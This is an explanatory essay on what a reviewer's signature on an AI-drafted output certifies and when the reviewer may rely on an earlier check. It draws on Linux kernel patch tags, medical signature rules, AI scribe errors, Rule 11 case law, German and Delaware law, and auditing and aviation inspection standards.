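# Signing off AI outputs under time pressure: when a reviewer may rely on an earlier check

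## What a reviewer's signature says about an AI output

A sign-off is a named person's approval to release work for others to use or act on. Doctors sign off letters, lawyers sign court filings and programmers approve changes to code. In all of these trades, the work now often starts as a draft from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, typically a language model, a program that produces text or code in response to a request. The reviewer, who signs, may have only minutes to decide and may hear that a colleague or a second program has already checked the draft.

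An earlier check is any inspection of the output, by a person or a machine, before the reviewer saw it. A reviewer who is told of one can re-verify the output or rely on the check. Re-verifying means testing the output again against its source, for example by comparing the doses with the patient's chart, looking up the cited case, or running the code. Reading the draft, even closely, does not count, because someone with only the draft can notice an odd sentence but cannot notice a plausible one that is false. Relying means accepting the result of the earlier check in place of one's own. Most reviewers do some of each, testing the two or three items that worry them and trusting the rest.

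### Three claims under one name

A person who signs an AI draft may be asserting that they read it (the reading claim), that they tested it against its sources (the testing claim), or only that they are satisfied that others did (the reliance claim). An ordinary signature does not show which claim the signer meant.

This can go wrong with hospital discharge letters, the summaries that wards send to patients' family doctors when the patients go home. Researchers at Imperial College London built an application that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to draft these letters from electronic patient records. They studied it on 1,294 real hospital stays, half of which received an AI draft. They designed the drafts for a clinician to review and edit before signing.

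Suppose a hospital doctor near the end of a shift opens an AI-drafted letter to a patient's family doctor, with the note "medicines checked by pharmacy" attached. The hospital doctor reads the letter, finds nothing strange and signs. The family doctor takes the signature to mean that the hospital doctor compared the list of medicines with the chart. The hospital's records office takes it to mean that a doctor looked at the letter before it went out. The signing doctor meant that they had read the letter and trusted the pharmacist on the medicines. Nobody has lied, but if the pharmacist only looked for drugs that interact badly, nobody has checked the doses, and the family doctor wrongly believes that two people have.

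The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, met this ambiguity long before AI drafts and dealt with it by splitting the mark of approval into several. They record approvals as tags, short lines that name a person and accompany a proposed code change, or "patch". Corbet (2007), in *RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*, pointed out that a Reviewed-by tag had begun to appear on patches before anyone had discussed what it meant. Replying the same day in *Re: RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*, Fitzhardinge (2007) took Acked-by to come from someone who did not object to the idea but "may not have read beyond the changelog", the author's own description of the change. He rated Tested-by higher, because that person had at least run the code.

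The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* now defines these tags. Tested-by records that the named person tested the patch successfully "in some environment". Reviewed-by states that the signer carried out a technical review, raised any concerns with the author, found the answers satisfactory and knows of no remaining problem serious enough to keep the patch out, but it explicitly disclaims any guarantee that the code will work. Acked-by now requires that the person at least reviewed the patch, though perhaps only the part that touches their own area, and the people who merge patches sometimes add the tag themselves after a casual "looks good to me". Signed-off-by, the tag that sounds most like an ordinary sign-off, shows that the signer helped to write the patch or passed it along, and certifies the right to contribute the code. On its own, it is not evidence that anyone tested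 the patch.

The kernel has no tag for the reliance claim, but it hardly needs one, because when a maintainer (a developer in charge of one part of the code) accepts a patch because of somebody's Tested-by, readers can see both the reliance and the tester's name. Under the kernel's rules, if the author changes the patch substantially, the Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags may no longer apply and should be removed, since the people named in them vouched for a different version.

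Few fields are this careful. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (2023), an American health insurer, accepts "Reviewed by", "Validated by", "Released by" and "Generated by" as wording for an electronic signature on a medical record, but rejects "Signed but not read". CSSC Operations' *Medicare Medical Records*, guidance for the US federal health insurance programme, also rejects that wording and warns that some automatic signature systems never let the clinician review an entry before signing it. Both lists require the signer to claim to have read the entry, but leave a later reader to guess at the other two claims. That may be enough for a payer, but the next doctor tends to assume much more.

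Some doctors in Canada mark a transcribed report "dictated but not read" so that it reaches the patient's chart without delay. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), in *Dictated but not read* (2016), notes that the mark alerts readers to an unchecked transcript. It still advises doctors to avoid the practice, because wrong information may stay in the record indefinitely and other doctors may rely on it when treating patients. The CMPA also advises doctors who come across the mark to contact the author if an error could have serious consequences or the entry is ambiguous. The mark discloses that the author has not checked the report, but leaves the checking to whoever reads it next.

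### Why AI drafts strain the practice

Language models make mistakes in good prose, without the misspellings or half-finished sentences that often reveal a human typist's errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* relays a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, about programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. One patient's test result had read "null demyelination", meaning the test had found no damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient learned of a condition the test had not found. Another scribe swapped a drug for one with a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

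The outlet treats these as real sentences that the scribes got slightly wrong, though the Prozac entry looks more like invention. A doctor might well have written any of the finished sentences. Only someone who remembers the consultation or has the test result open can tell that they are false, so a reviewer can honestly claim to have read the output and still pass on the error. The cases Healthwatch gathered show what kind of error occurs but not how often. Healthwatch did find that patients were often the ones who noticed.

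Some AI errors are much more obvious, and reading does catch those, but the signature can still end up on the wrong text. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, and Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health, had summarised a hospital document for his family doctor's practice. The summary wrongly listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

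According to the health service's representative, a staff member spotted the mistake and began correcting the summary, but lost track and "inadvertently saved the original version". He called it a one-off human error and stressed that a human reviews every document before the practice files it. By his own account, a human had reviewed this one too, and had found the error but filed the uncorrected version by mistake. Another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when the system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That seems the better explanation, because each false draft gives a busy person another error to correct and another chance to save the wrong file.

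Better models do not remove the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided by more than a hundred experts, found that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, but leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, cites earlier research in which higher accuracy strengthened users' trust and made them more likely to accept the errors that remained. A reviewer who stays alert when a tool is wrong one time in ten may not do so when it is wrong one time in 500, and the letter containing that error still goes to a patient.

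A model can draft a letter in seconds, but a person still needs as long as before to compare it with the chart. If the comparison takes ten minutes and twelve drafts arrive every hour, one reviewer can check only six of them. The other six will go out with the same signature, so a reader can't tell from the signature which letters were checked.

After the Linux kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, Levin proposed written guidance for AI tools in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. The current text, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, says that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". An AI assistant that reports a non-trivial bug must try to produce a reproducer, a way of triggering the fault on demand, and must state anything it could not build or test. AI agents may not add a Signed-off-by tag. The human who submits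 the code must review all of it and take full responsibility, and a separate Assisted-by tag records the tool and model version. The tags therefore show later readers what drafted the code and who is responsible for it, but not whether it was tested.

### Whether reliance was reasonable, and whether it works

People arguing about a bad sign-off often confuse two questions. The first is whether the reviewer acted reasonably in relying on the earlier check. Courts, regulators and professional bodies decide this by looking at what the reviewer knew, or should have known, at the time. The second is whether relying on that kind of check catches errors, which experiments and error counts can measure. The answers can differ, because a reviewer may have had good reason to trust a kind of check that misses errors.

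The legal question depends mostly on the standard of care, which is the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person, or a competent professional, in the same circumstances. CMPA describes a doctor who treats a patient based on a report that the doctor knows its author never reviewed. If an error in the report harms the patient, a court will decide on the particular facts whether relying on it was negligent. A court could also hold the author to a high standard for unreviewed notes that the author knew others would use.

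Some duties are stricter than this. The holder of a non-delegable duty may hand over the work, and in a large organisation usually has to, but stays answerable if a colleague does it badly. The kernel's rule for AI-written code is similar, though it is a project's rule and not a law.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots given this advice followed it, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it, while a quarter of those using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine. Milder versions occur with language models and in office work.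 Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task because others share it, and it can happen without a machine. Two colleagues who each know that the other will also read a contract may both read it a little less closely, perhaps without realizing it. A reviewer who hears that "someone has checked this" is open to social loafing if a colleague did the check, to automation bias if a program did, and often to both.

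A person can make an error without being to blame, as an example from Jovchevski and colleagues shows. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if no contrary evidence is available. The aircraft is on the wrong course in both cases. They link failing to consult easily available evidence with negligence, and they treat seeing the evidence and deferring to the machine anyway as a separate case. They also suggest that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias at all. These distinctions are a sensible way to allocate criticism, but they don't help a patient whose letter contains the wrong dose.

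Researchers on trust in automation use a different standard, which depends on the outcome. Romeo and Conti count reliance as appropriate when people rely on the machine where it is accurate and refuse where it is not. On that definition, a doctor who signs an unread letter that happens to be correct has relied appropriately, and a doctor who trusts an excellent laboratory on the one day it mixes up two samples has not. A court would judge the two doctors in nearly the opposite way. Neither definition is mistaken, but a finding on whether reliance was appropriate in the researchers' sense cannot show that a reviewer was careless, and a ruling that a reviewer acted reasonably is no evidence that the method works.

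Extra signatures don't settle either question. Five lawyers signed one unchecked brief, and inspectors find fewer missed defects after a robot's check. The first question a reviewer meets is whether the signature in front of them allows any reliance on an earlier check.

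## Whether the signature allows reliance on someone else's check

Whether a signer may rely on someone else's check depends mainly on the rule that requires the signature, and much less on how good the check was. Some rules require the signer to make the judgement personally, so a colleague's judgement, however sound, is not enough. Others require only reasonable care, which a signer can often take by relying on a competent colleague. With an expert's report and ten minutes to decide, a director approving a merger for a Delaware company may usually rely on the report, but a doctor signing an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation in California has to consider the patient's own history.

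Rules that permit reliance on an earlier check also limit it. Most commonly, a reviewer may not rely on the check if there is a warning sign, meaning a fact that would make a reasonable reviewer doubt it.

### Duties that stay with the signer

American health insurers often decide before a treatment whether it is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay for it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

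An insurer may still use software in its reviews if the software meets the law's conditions, and a colleague may assemble the file. But a physician who signs a denial because the software recommended it, or because a colleague noted that the case failed the criteria, has not made the decision that the statute requires, even if the denial was medically correct. The physician may not rely on the recommendation or the note for that decision, even when there is no warning sign.

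Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. A second person who approves the match because the first one did has not separately verified it. The two may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. The article does not settle whether the second person may see the first one's answer before checking the match.

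The two-person requirement also has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and those are the fields where one would most expect to find such systems.

The duty does not apply yet. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply to biometrics in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the reasons. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Omnibus*, written after the political agreement of May 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes biometrics. Until then, an organisation that lets one person confirm a match does not breach Article 14(5), though it may breach other law, such as data protection law.

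Engineers in the United States mark drawings with a personal seal regulated by state licensing laws. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids them to sign "any plan or document not prepared under their direction and control", or one on a subject in which they lack competence. An engineer who seals a drawing therefore vouches for how it was made as well as for the result. Reading a finished drawing from outside closely does not entitle an engineer to seal it, and neither does learning that another engineer has read it.

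The code does let one engineer coordinate a project and seal the documents for all of it, provided that each technical segment is signed and sealed by the qualified engineer who prepared it. Later readers can then see whose judgement each part relies on, as they can with the Linux kernel's tags. The code does not specify how much control an engineer needs over a program's output. An engineer who chose the inputs, ran the calculation and tested the result can fairly claim direction and control, but would struggle to do so after receiving the output shortly before a deadline with a note that it had passed a check.

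### What a lawyer certifies under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs papers filed in civil cases in the federal trial courts, and it is harder to classify. At least one of a party's lawyers must sign each paper. The official print of the *Rules of Civil Procedure* includes the text of the rule and the notes in which its drafting committee explained each revision. By presenting a paper to the court, a lawyer certifies four things:

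- The lawyer is not presenting it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
- Existing law, or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law, supports its legal contentions.
- Its factual contentions have evidentiary support, or the paper identifies them as likely to have it after further investigation.
- The evidence warrants its denials of the other side's facts, or the paper identifies them as reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

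The lawyer certifies all this to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Before 1993, the lawyer also expressly certified having read the paper. The committee removed those words as unnecessary because nobody could meet the other obligations without reading it. By signing under Rule 11, a lawyer therefore still implies that they have read the paper, and also certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, which may or may not involve checking the paper against its sources.

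The leading authority on the personal nature of this duty is the Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore sued over a film script on behalf of its author and signed papers alleging that the defendants had forged the author's signature on documents granting them rights in the script. The trial judge concluded that the forgery claim had no basis in fact and that LeFlore had not investigated it sufficiently. He imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's law firm, then moved half of it to LeFlore because the firm had not existed for much of the case. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the firm had to pay anything.

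The justices held, eight to one, that only the individual lawyer who signed could be sanctioned, not the firm. The rule at that time allowed sanctions against "the person who signed", which Justice Scalia read as the individual. He reasoned that a signing lawyer cannot rely on a trusted subordinate or a partner to decide that a paper is sound, because the signature represents both that the paper is sound and that the signer "personally has applied his own judgment". Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that penalizing firms would lead them to supervise their lawyers better, without necessarily weakening the signer's own responsibility.

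The committee later adopted much of Marshall's view on who pays. Since 1993, a court that sanctions a lawyer must ordinarily hold the firm jointly responsible. But the note to the same amendment still calls the signer's responsibility "nondelegable", so the signer's duty to use personal judgement remained even though the signer was no longer the only one who could be sanctioned. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court had already extended that duty to clients who sign papers themselves.

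### Two readings of the same rule

The committee's note of 1983 supports some reliance on another lawyer's check, although *Pavelic* seems to rule it out. The note was written for the version of the rule that the justices were interpreting in that case. It tells judges to avoid hindsight and to ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer submitted the paper. It also lists factors that may bear on whether an inquiry was reasonable, including how much time the signer had to investigate, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, and whether the signer "depended on forwarding counsel or another member of the bar". Forwarding counsel is a lawyer who passes a case on to another. If dependence on another lawyer can make an inquiry reasonable, then the duty cannot require every signer to repeat every check.

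*The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025) collects decisions on both sides of whether a signer may rely on someone else's check. Many concern local counsel, lawyers who practise where the court sits and sign papers written by a lead lawyer elsewhere. Their position is similar to that of anyone who approves a finished draft.

The strict reading is clearest in *Val-Land Farms v. Third National Bank* (1991). A lead lawyer from Chicago and two local lawyers from Knoxville represented potato growers who sued the bank of a bankrupt customer. The trial court called one of their legal theories "ludicrous" and sanctioned all three lawyers. On appeal, the lawyers argued that the Knoxville pair should not be sanctioned if they had relied on the Chicago lawyer's material. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that Rule 11 contains no safe harbour for a signer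 who relies on co-counsel, and that if the two had signed solely on the Chicago lawyer's word, then "so much the worse for them".

Later trial courts have ruled similarly. In *Cedar Lane Technologies v. Blackmagic Design* (2020), a local lawyer admitted that he had filed his co-counsel's brief without reviewing it, though he knew enough law to see that its argument was frivolous. The court fined him $500. In *Williams v. The Estates LLC* (2023), a local lawyer swore that, while he was on vacation, his colleague had filed a motion bearing his electronic signature. The judge fined him $2,500, partly because he had let the colleague use his signature freely and had not corrected the record after seeing the motion.

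A signer also cannot reduce the duty by adding a title that suggests a limited role. Alan Dershowitz, the retired Harvard law professor, authorised his signature on papers challenging Arizona's election procedures and marked the first of them "of counsel", meaning that he had played only a limited part. In 2023, the trial judge held that Rule 11 makes no distinction between titles and ordered him to pay $12,200 of the other side's legal fees. The Ninth Circuit set the order aside in 2025 because it had never announced such a rule before, but it adopted the rule for future cases.

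Appeal courts have also supported the lenient reading. In *Smith v. Our Lady of the Lake Hospital* (1992), the Fifth Circuit held that a lawyer who receives a case from another lawyer may place "some reliance" on that lawyer's investigation, and the Eighth Circuit said much the same in *Miller v. Bittner* (1993). *Sanctions Under Rule 11* (Solovy, Hirsch and Simpson, 2010) reports that the forwarding lawyer in *Miller* had not mentioned an earlier adverse ruling, and that the court thought the new lawyers could reasonably expect to be told of one. It also cites *CTC Imports and Exports v. Nigerian Petroleum* (1991), in which the Third Circuit reversed a sanction because the local lawyer could not reasonably have obtained the information in question. These courts ruled after *Pavelic*, so they evidently did not think it had abolished reliance.

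The courts in all three appeals applied the rule as it stood before the 1993 amendment, but the lenient reading has survived the change. In 2021, a federal court in Minnesota accepted the inquiry of a local lawyer who had signed a paper containing improper statements. An outsider would have had to read a state court's order closely to spot the problem, and lead counsel had assured the local lawyer that the filing was sound.

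The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the language. The Knoxville lawyers could have seen the weakness of their legal theory by reading the complaint and looking up the law, while the lawyers in *Miller* and *CTC Imports* lacked a fact that someone else held. A signer has a fair chance of excusing reliance on a colleague if the problem was hidden, but very little chance if it was visible on the page or could be found in a library.

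The Third Circuit's *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc.* (1994) fits this pattern, and its judges acknowledged the tension between having a personal duty and being allowed to rely on others. In November 1992, a securities lawyer named Malone read in the *Wall Street Journal* that insiders at a health company had sold shares before the price fell. He gathered press stories, financial data and regulatory filings, and sued the same day. Two other lawyers, Levin and Sklar, read the article and Malone's filing. Two days after the article appeared, they filed a copy of the complaint for their own clients, changing little more than the names and the number of shares.

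The trial judge thought that Malone had investigated the company's conduct adequately and faulted him only over his choice of client to represent the other shareholders. The judge still sanctioned Levin and Sklar, who had relied on Malone's investigation without looking at what he had collected. The Third Circuit upheld the sanctions of $1,428 each. Levin and Sklar could have asked Malone for the documents, visited his office in a nearby suburb or obtained the papers from public sources, and they had no deadline to meet. They had also relied on him for the whole case, not just a small part of it.

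An adequate earlier check therefore did not protect the people who relied on it. The judges added that a lawyer's fault depends on whether the lawyer inquired adequately, not on whether the paper turns out to be right.

*Garr* gives the most workable account of the rule, though its conflict with *Val-Land* remains. A signer may rely on information from someone else, as a lawyer relies on witnesses to a road accident, but must know enough about it to form a judgement. Richmond similarly advises local counsel to read every paper, question the lead lawyer where necessary, and insist on edits or more research before signing. He also thinks courts should sometimes judge local counsel more leniently than the lead lawyer. Solovy and colleagues recommend that local counsel assume they have an independent duty, which is safer for anyone who cannot predict which reading a judge will prefer.

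Even courts that allow reliance consider warning signs. The lawyer in *Cedar Lane* made his position worse by repeating his colleague's explanation for a missed hearing when, in the judge's view, it was already obvious that he could not trust the colleague. Solovy and colleagues report that a lawyer who hears an implausible story from a client must investigate further. They also report that the Ninth Circuit upheld sanctions on a lawyer who relied "blindly" on a private investigator's word that sworn statements were authentic.

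Someone may also be unable to rely on a colleague's work when the two divide a job and information doesn't pass between them. In a Seventh Circuit case that Solovy and colleagues describe, a law firm assigned foreclosures to one lawyer and the related evictions to another. The eviction lawyer sought possession of a home whose owner had never received proper notice of the foreclosure suit, and argued that the division of labour excused him. The court rejected this argument, faulted the firm for having no way to pass on the information, and upheld an order sending every lawyer in the firm to a 16-hour course on civil procedure.

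Little of this helps a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief after hearing that a colleague has confirmed the citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in minutes, so an invented citation is a visible error, and courts have had little patience with lawyers who miss one.

### Duties of care that permit reliance

German doctors work under a much more generous rule called the principle of trust (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*). Judges first developed it for road traffic, where a driver may normally assume that other drivers will obey the rules. The principle is not written in statute. The German Civil Code requires treatment that meets generally recognised professional standards, and the courts have worked out what this means when several doctors share a patient. Specialists who work side by side may each assume that the others are doing their own jobs with proper care. For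 example, a surgeon need not check the anaesthetist's dose.

Letting a surgeon and an anaesthetist rely on each other's work is sensible because each is usually worse at the other's job, and a surgeon who also monitors the anaesthetic has less attention for the operation. This permission ends when either doctor notices, or plainly should notice, an error or a lack of competence in the other. It is also weaker between a senior doctor and a trainee, because the senior doctor's job includes supervision.

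The principle does not cover dangers that arise only from combining two doctors' methods. In 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a child was severely burned during a squint operation. The anaesthetist supplied oxygen through a tube near the face while the eye surgeon used a hot instrument to stop bleeding, and the oxygen fed a flame. Each method was acceptable on its own. The court held that the doctors had to coordinate to exclude such a risk and could not simply trust each other. A similar gap between two people's work left the doses in the discharge letter described earlier unchecked.

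Under section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors are also protected when they rely on anyone else about matters they reasonably believe are within that person's professional or expert competence, if the company, or someone acting for it, chose that person with reasonable care.

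The Delaware Supreme Court set out limits on directors' reliance on experts in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a suit by Disney shareholders over a departing president's severance package worth about $140 million. Shareholders can defeat a claim of reliance by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, did not reasonably believe the expert was competent on the subject, or were to blame for choosing the expert carelessly. They can also show that an issue was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. A director who never took in the expert's report has therefore not relied on it for this purpose.

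Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 has different rules on relying on someone else's check for different parts of a single document. When a company offers securities to the public, it files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors may sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the issue). The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. The others can, but this defence works differently in different parts of the statement.

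Defendants must show that they investigated the ordinary parts reasonably and then had reasonable ground to believe, and did believe, that the statements were true. Defendants other than the expert need not investigate parts made on an expert's authority, such as accounts certified by an auditor. They must show only that they "had no reasonable ground to believe and did not believe" that the statements were untrue. The expert must consent in writing to being named, so that investors know whom to hold responsible.

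A warning sign removes this defence because it gives a reasonable ground for disbelief. In 2004, a federal judge in New York refused to rule before trial in favour of the banks that had sold bonds for WorldCom, a telephone company that had falsified its accounts. She held that a jury should decide whether warning signs had obliged the banks to investigate the audited figures. She also held that quarterly accounts which the auditors had reviewed, but not audited, did not count as an expert's part, so the banks could not treat this lighter check as a full one even though the same firm had done both.

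### When a program did the earlier check

The rules that permit reliance mostly refer to people. The 1983 note to Rule 11 mentions another member of the bar, section 11 requires an expert who can consent in writing, and the principle of trust applies between colleagues with their own professional duties. Section 141(e) lists officers, employees, committees and "any other person", although it also covers company records, and a director might argue that these include a program's output. Under this wording, a reviewer who is told that "the system checked it" has a weaker case for relying on the check than one who is told that a named pharmacist or auditor did it.

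If a competent person ran the program, understood its limits and vouched for the result, the reviewer can rely on that person. Rule 11's reasonableness standard might also allow some reliance on a good checking program, at least for facts that a lawyer cannot easily confirm. But where the signer must decide in person, as under the Californian law, neither the program nor its operator can make the decision for them.

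| Rule | Who may be relied on | What ends reliance |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Nobody, for a decision to deny, delay or modify care; others may prepare the file | Nothing to end: the licensed professional must decide |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), from 2 December 2027 | Nobody: two people must verify the match separately | Nothing to end, though some police, border and asylum uses may be exempt |
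| Engineer's seal, under the professional engineers' code | Qualified engineers who prepared and sealed their own segments | A segment without its own engineer's seal, or work outside the signer's direction and control |
| Rule 11, strict reading | Nobody, for the judgement that the paper is sound | Nothing to end: relying on co-counsel is no defence |
| Rule 11, lenient reading | Another lawyer or a client, mainly for facts the signer cannot readily obtain | A warning sign, easy access to the source, or reliance for the whole case |
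| German principle of trust | A colleague from another specialty, for that colleague's own work | A visible error or lack of competence, a duty to supervise, or a danger from combining two methods |
| Delaware section 141(e) | Officers, employees, board committees and carefully chosen experts | Bad faith, a subject outside the expert's competence, careless selection, or an obvious issue that the board ignored |
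| Securities Act section 11 | A named expert who consented, for the part made on that expert's authority | Reasonable ground to believe that the part is untrue, or a lighter check than certification |

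## How to judge an earlier check before relying on it

A signer whose rule allows reliance still has to judge the check itself. In *Garr*, the investigation was adequate, and the court still sanctioned the two lawyers who had relied on it without looking at what it contained. Looking need not take long if the reviewer knows what to ask:

- What did the check cover?
- Who or what made it?
- Was the checker independent of the author?
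- Have the output or its circumstances changed since?
- Is there a record?

Auditors, airlines and clinical laboratories had to answer these questions long before AI drafting, and turned many of the answers into rules. The most detailed rules are in ISA 330, an auditing standard written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and adopted by national regulators. Ireland's version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 330* (2018), follows the international text closely.

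ISA 330 covers how far auditors may rely on a company's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts, such as a rule that a second employee must approve every payment. An auditor who has good evidence that this rule works can test fewer payments. A reviewer who hears that someone has already checked a draft is in much the same position as the auditor.

### What the check covered

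People usually describe a check too briefly to show what it covered. "Citations checked" on a draft brief may mean only that someone confirmed that the cited cases exist, or it may mean that someone read each case and confirmed that it supports the sentence citing it. A model can cite a real case for a proposition that the case rejects, and confirming that the case exists will not catch that error.

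It also matters whether the earlier check started from the output or from the source. Suppose an AI-drafted discharge letter leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy. A pharmacist finds each medicine from the letter in the chart and confirms the dose. They all match, so the pharmacist marks the letter as checked without noticing the omission. Going through the chart and looking for each item in the letter would have exposed it. Auditors similarly distinguish recorded sales that never happened from real sales missing from the accounts, and ISA 330's guidance notes that some tests suit one of these problems better than the other.

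To establish that a control works, ISA 330 also requires auditors to combine inquiry with other procedures, and to find out how the company applied the control, how consistently, and "by whom or by what means". The more they intend to rely on the control, the more persuasive their evidence must be. A reviewer with ten minutes can't investigate like an auditor, but can ask to see what the checker produced, such as the pharmacist's marked-up list, which is much better than asking whether the check was done.

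Under ISA 330, an auditor who finds an error in the accounts must consider whether a control has failed, but finding no errors "does not provide audit evidence" that the control works. Similarly, if a doctor finds one wrong dose in a letter marked "checked", that is a warning sign about the other checked letters. If the doctor looks closely at twenty checked letters and finds nothing wrong, that doesn't show the check works, because the drafts may have been right before anybody checked them.

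### Who or what made the check

US airline rules require a separate inspection of any maintenance work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Inspectors must have the right certificate, training and authorisation, and the airline must keep a current list of their names, job titles and the inspections each may perform. A doctor who reads "medicines checked by pharmacy" can't tell who did the check or what they were qualified to check. It may have been a senior pharmacist, a student, or a program that looks for dangerous combinations of drugs.

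Clinical laboratories often let software release unremarkable test results without human review, because their analysers produce more results than staff can read. This practice is known as autoverification. The 2012 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, required a laboratory to define and approve the criteria for automatic release, validate them before use, and verify them again after any system change that might affect them. The laboratory also had to be able to flag interference in the sample, such as ruptured red blood cells, and to suspend automatic release quickly.

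Suppose a laboratory automatically releases potassium results between 3.5 and 5.2 millimoles per litre, provided that the analyser reports no problem and the result is close to the patient's previous one. A result of 6.8 waits for a member of staff, who may find that ruptured cells leaked potassium into the sample. The automatic check works badly when a wrong result looks normal. If someone swaps the tubes of two healthy patients, both results may fall inside the limits and be released.

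The laboratories' method can work for the parts of an AI draft that software can compare with a source or a fixed limit. A program can check each dose in a letter against the chart and hold the letter if any differ. A sentence explaining why a doctor stopped a treatment has no equivalent limit, so the success of autoverification is a poor argument for sending whole letters without review.

Under ISA 330, auditors must consider whether a control is manual or automated. An ordinary program applies the same rule to every case until somebody changes it, so testing it today is good evidence of how it will work tomorrow. A person may check well in the morning but badly at the end of a shift. Like people, language models can give different answers to the same question, and like ordinary programs, they can repeat one mistake across thousands of documents.

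### Whether the checker was independent of the author

The American airline rules bar anyone who did a piece of work from carrying out its required inspection. They also allow only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, to overrule the inspector. Otherwise, a maintenance manager who needed the aircraft back in service could overrule the inspector. A junior lawyer who checks a partner's brief an hour before the filing deadline did not write it, but may not feel free to find a serious problem.

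European aviation guidance lets people reinspect their own work only when nobody else qualified is available and the circumstances are unforeseen. An employer's failure to roster a second person does not count as unforeseen. By that standard, an office could not let people check their own AI drafts every week because everybody else is busy.

For the purpose of judging a check, the person who requested an AI draft counts as one of its authors. They did not write the sentences, but they chose which documents the model saw. If they forgot to supply a patient's latest blood test, they will probably forget it again when they check the letter. A second person who opens the chart afresh is a better checker.

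Two people can also make the same mistake by using the same source. If a model drafts a letter from a faulty summary of the chart and a nurse checks the letter against that summary, the error survives even if the nurse is careful and had no part in the drafting. Lawyers run the same risk when they copy citations from an earlier brief, assuming its author had checked them.

### What has changed since the check

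ISA 330 is most specific about the age of a check. Before relying on a test of a control from a previous audit, an auditor must find out whether the control has changed significantly, by asking and also by observing or inspecting. If a change affects the relevance of the old evidence, the auditor must test the control again in the current audit. Otherwise, the auditor must still test it at least once in every third audit, so a test passed in the 2024 audit can support the 2025 and 2026 audits, but the control needs a new test in 2027.

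Auditors must also test some controls every year, so that they cannot test everything in one year and nothing in the next two. If a control guards against a risk the auditor has judged significant, the auditor must test it in the current period, however well it worked before.

Under the standard, auditors should also consider whether an unchanged control has itself become a risk because circumstances have changed. This risk is easy to overlook with documents. A pharmacist may confirm the dose in a letter on Monday, and the letter may be unchanged on Wednesday, but if the patient's kidneys began to fail on Tuesday, the dose may now be dangerous.

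More often, the document changes after the check. A doctor might ask a model to shorten a letter that the pharmacist has already approved. The model may rewrite the letter instead of only deleting sentences, and a dose of 2.5 milligrams can become 25 while the "checked" mark stays at the top.

British airworthiness requirements call for two people to inspect an aircraft's control systems after work on them. If anyone later disturbs the system, the disturbed part needs another double inspection before the aircraft flies. Similarly, Linux kernel developers drop a patch's Tested-by tag after a substantial change. A mechanic generally knows which part they disturbed, but a model asked for one change may alter any sentence. To limit a new check to the altered parts, the reviewer needs the version that the checker saw and a program that compares it with the current draft. Without the older version,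 the reviewer should treat the whole draft as unchecked.

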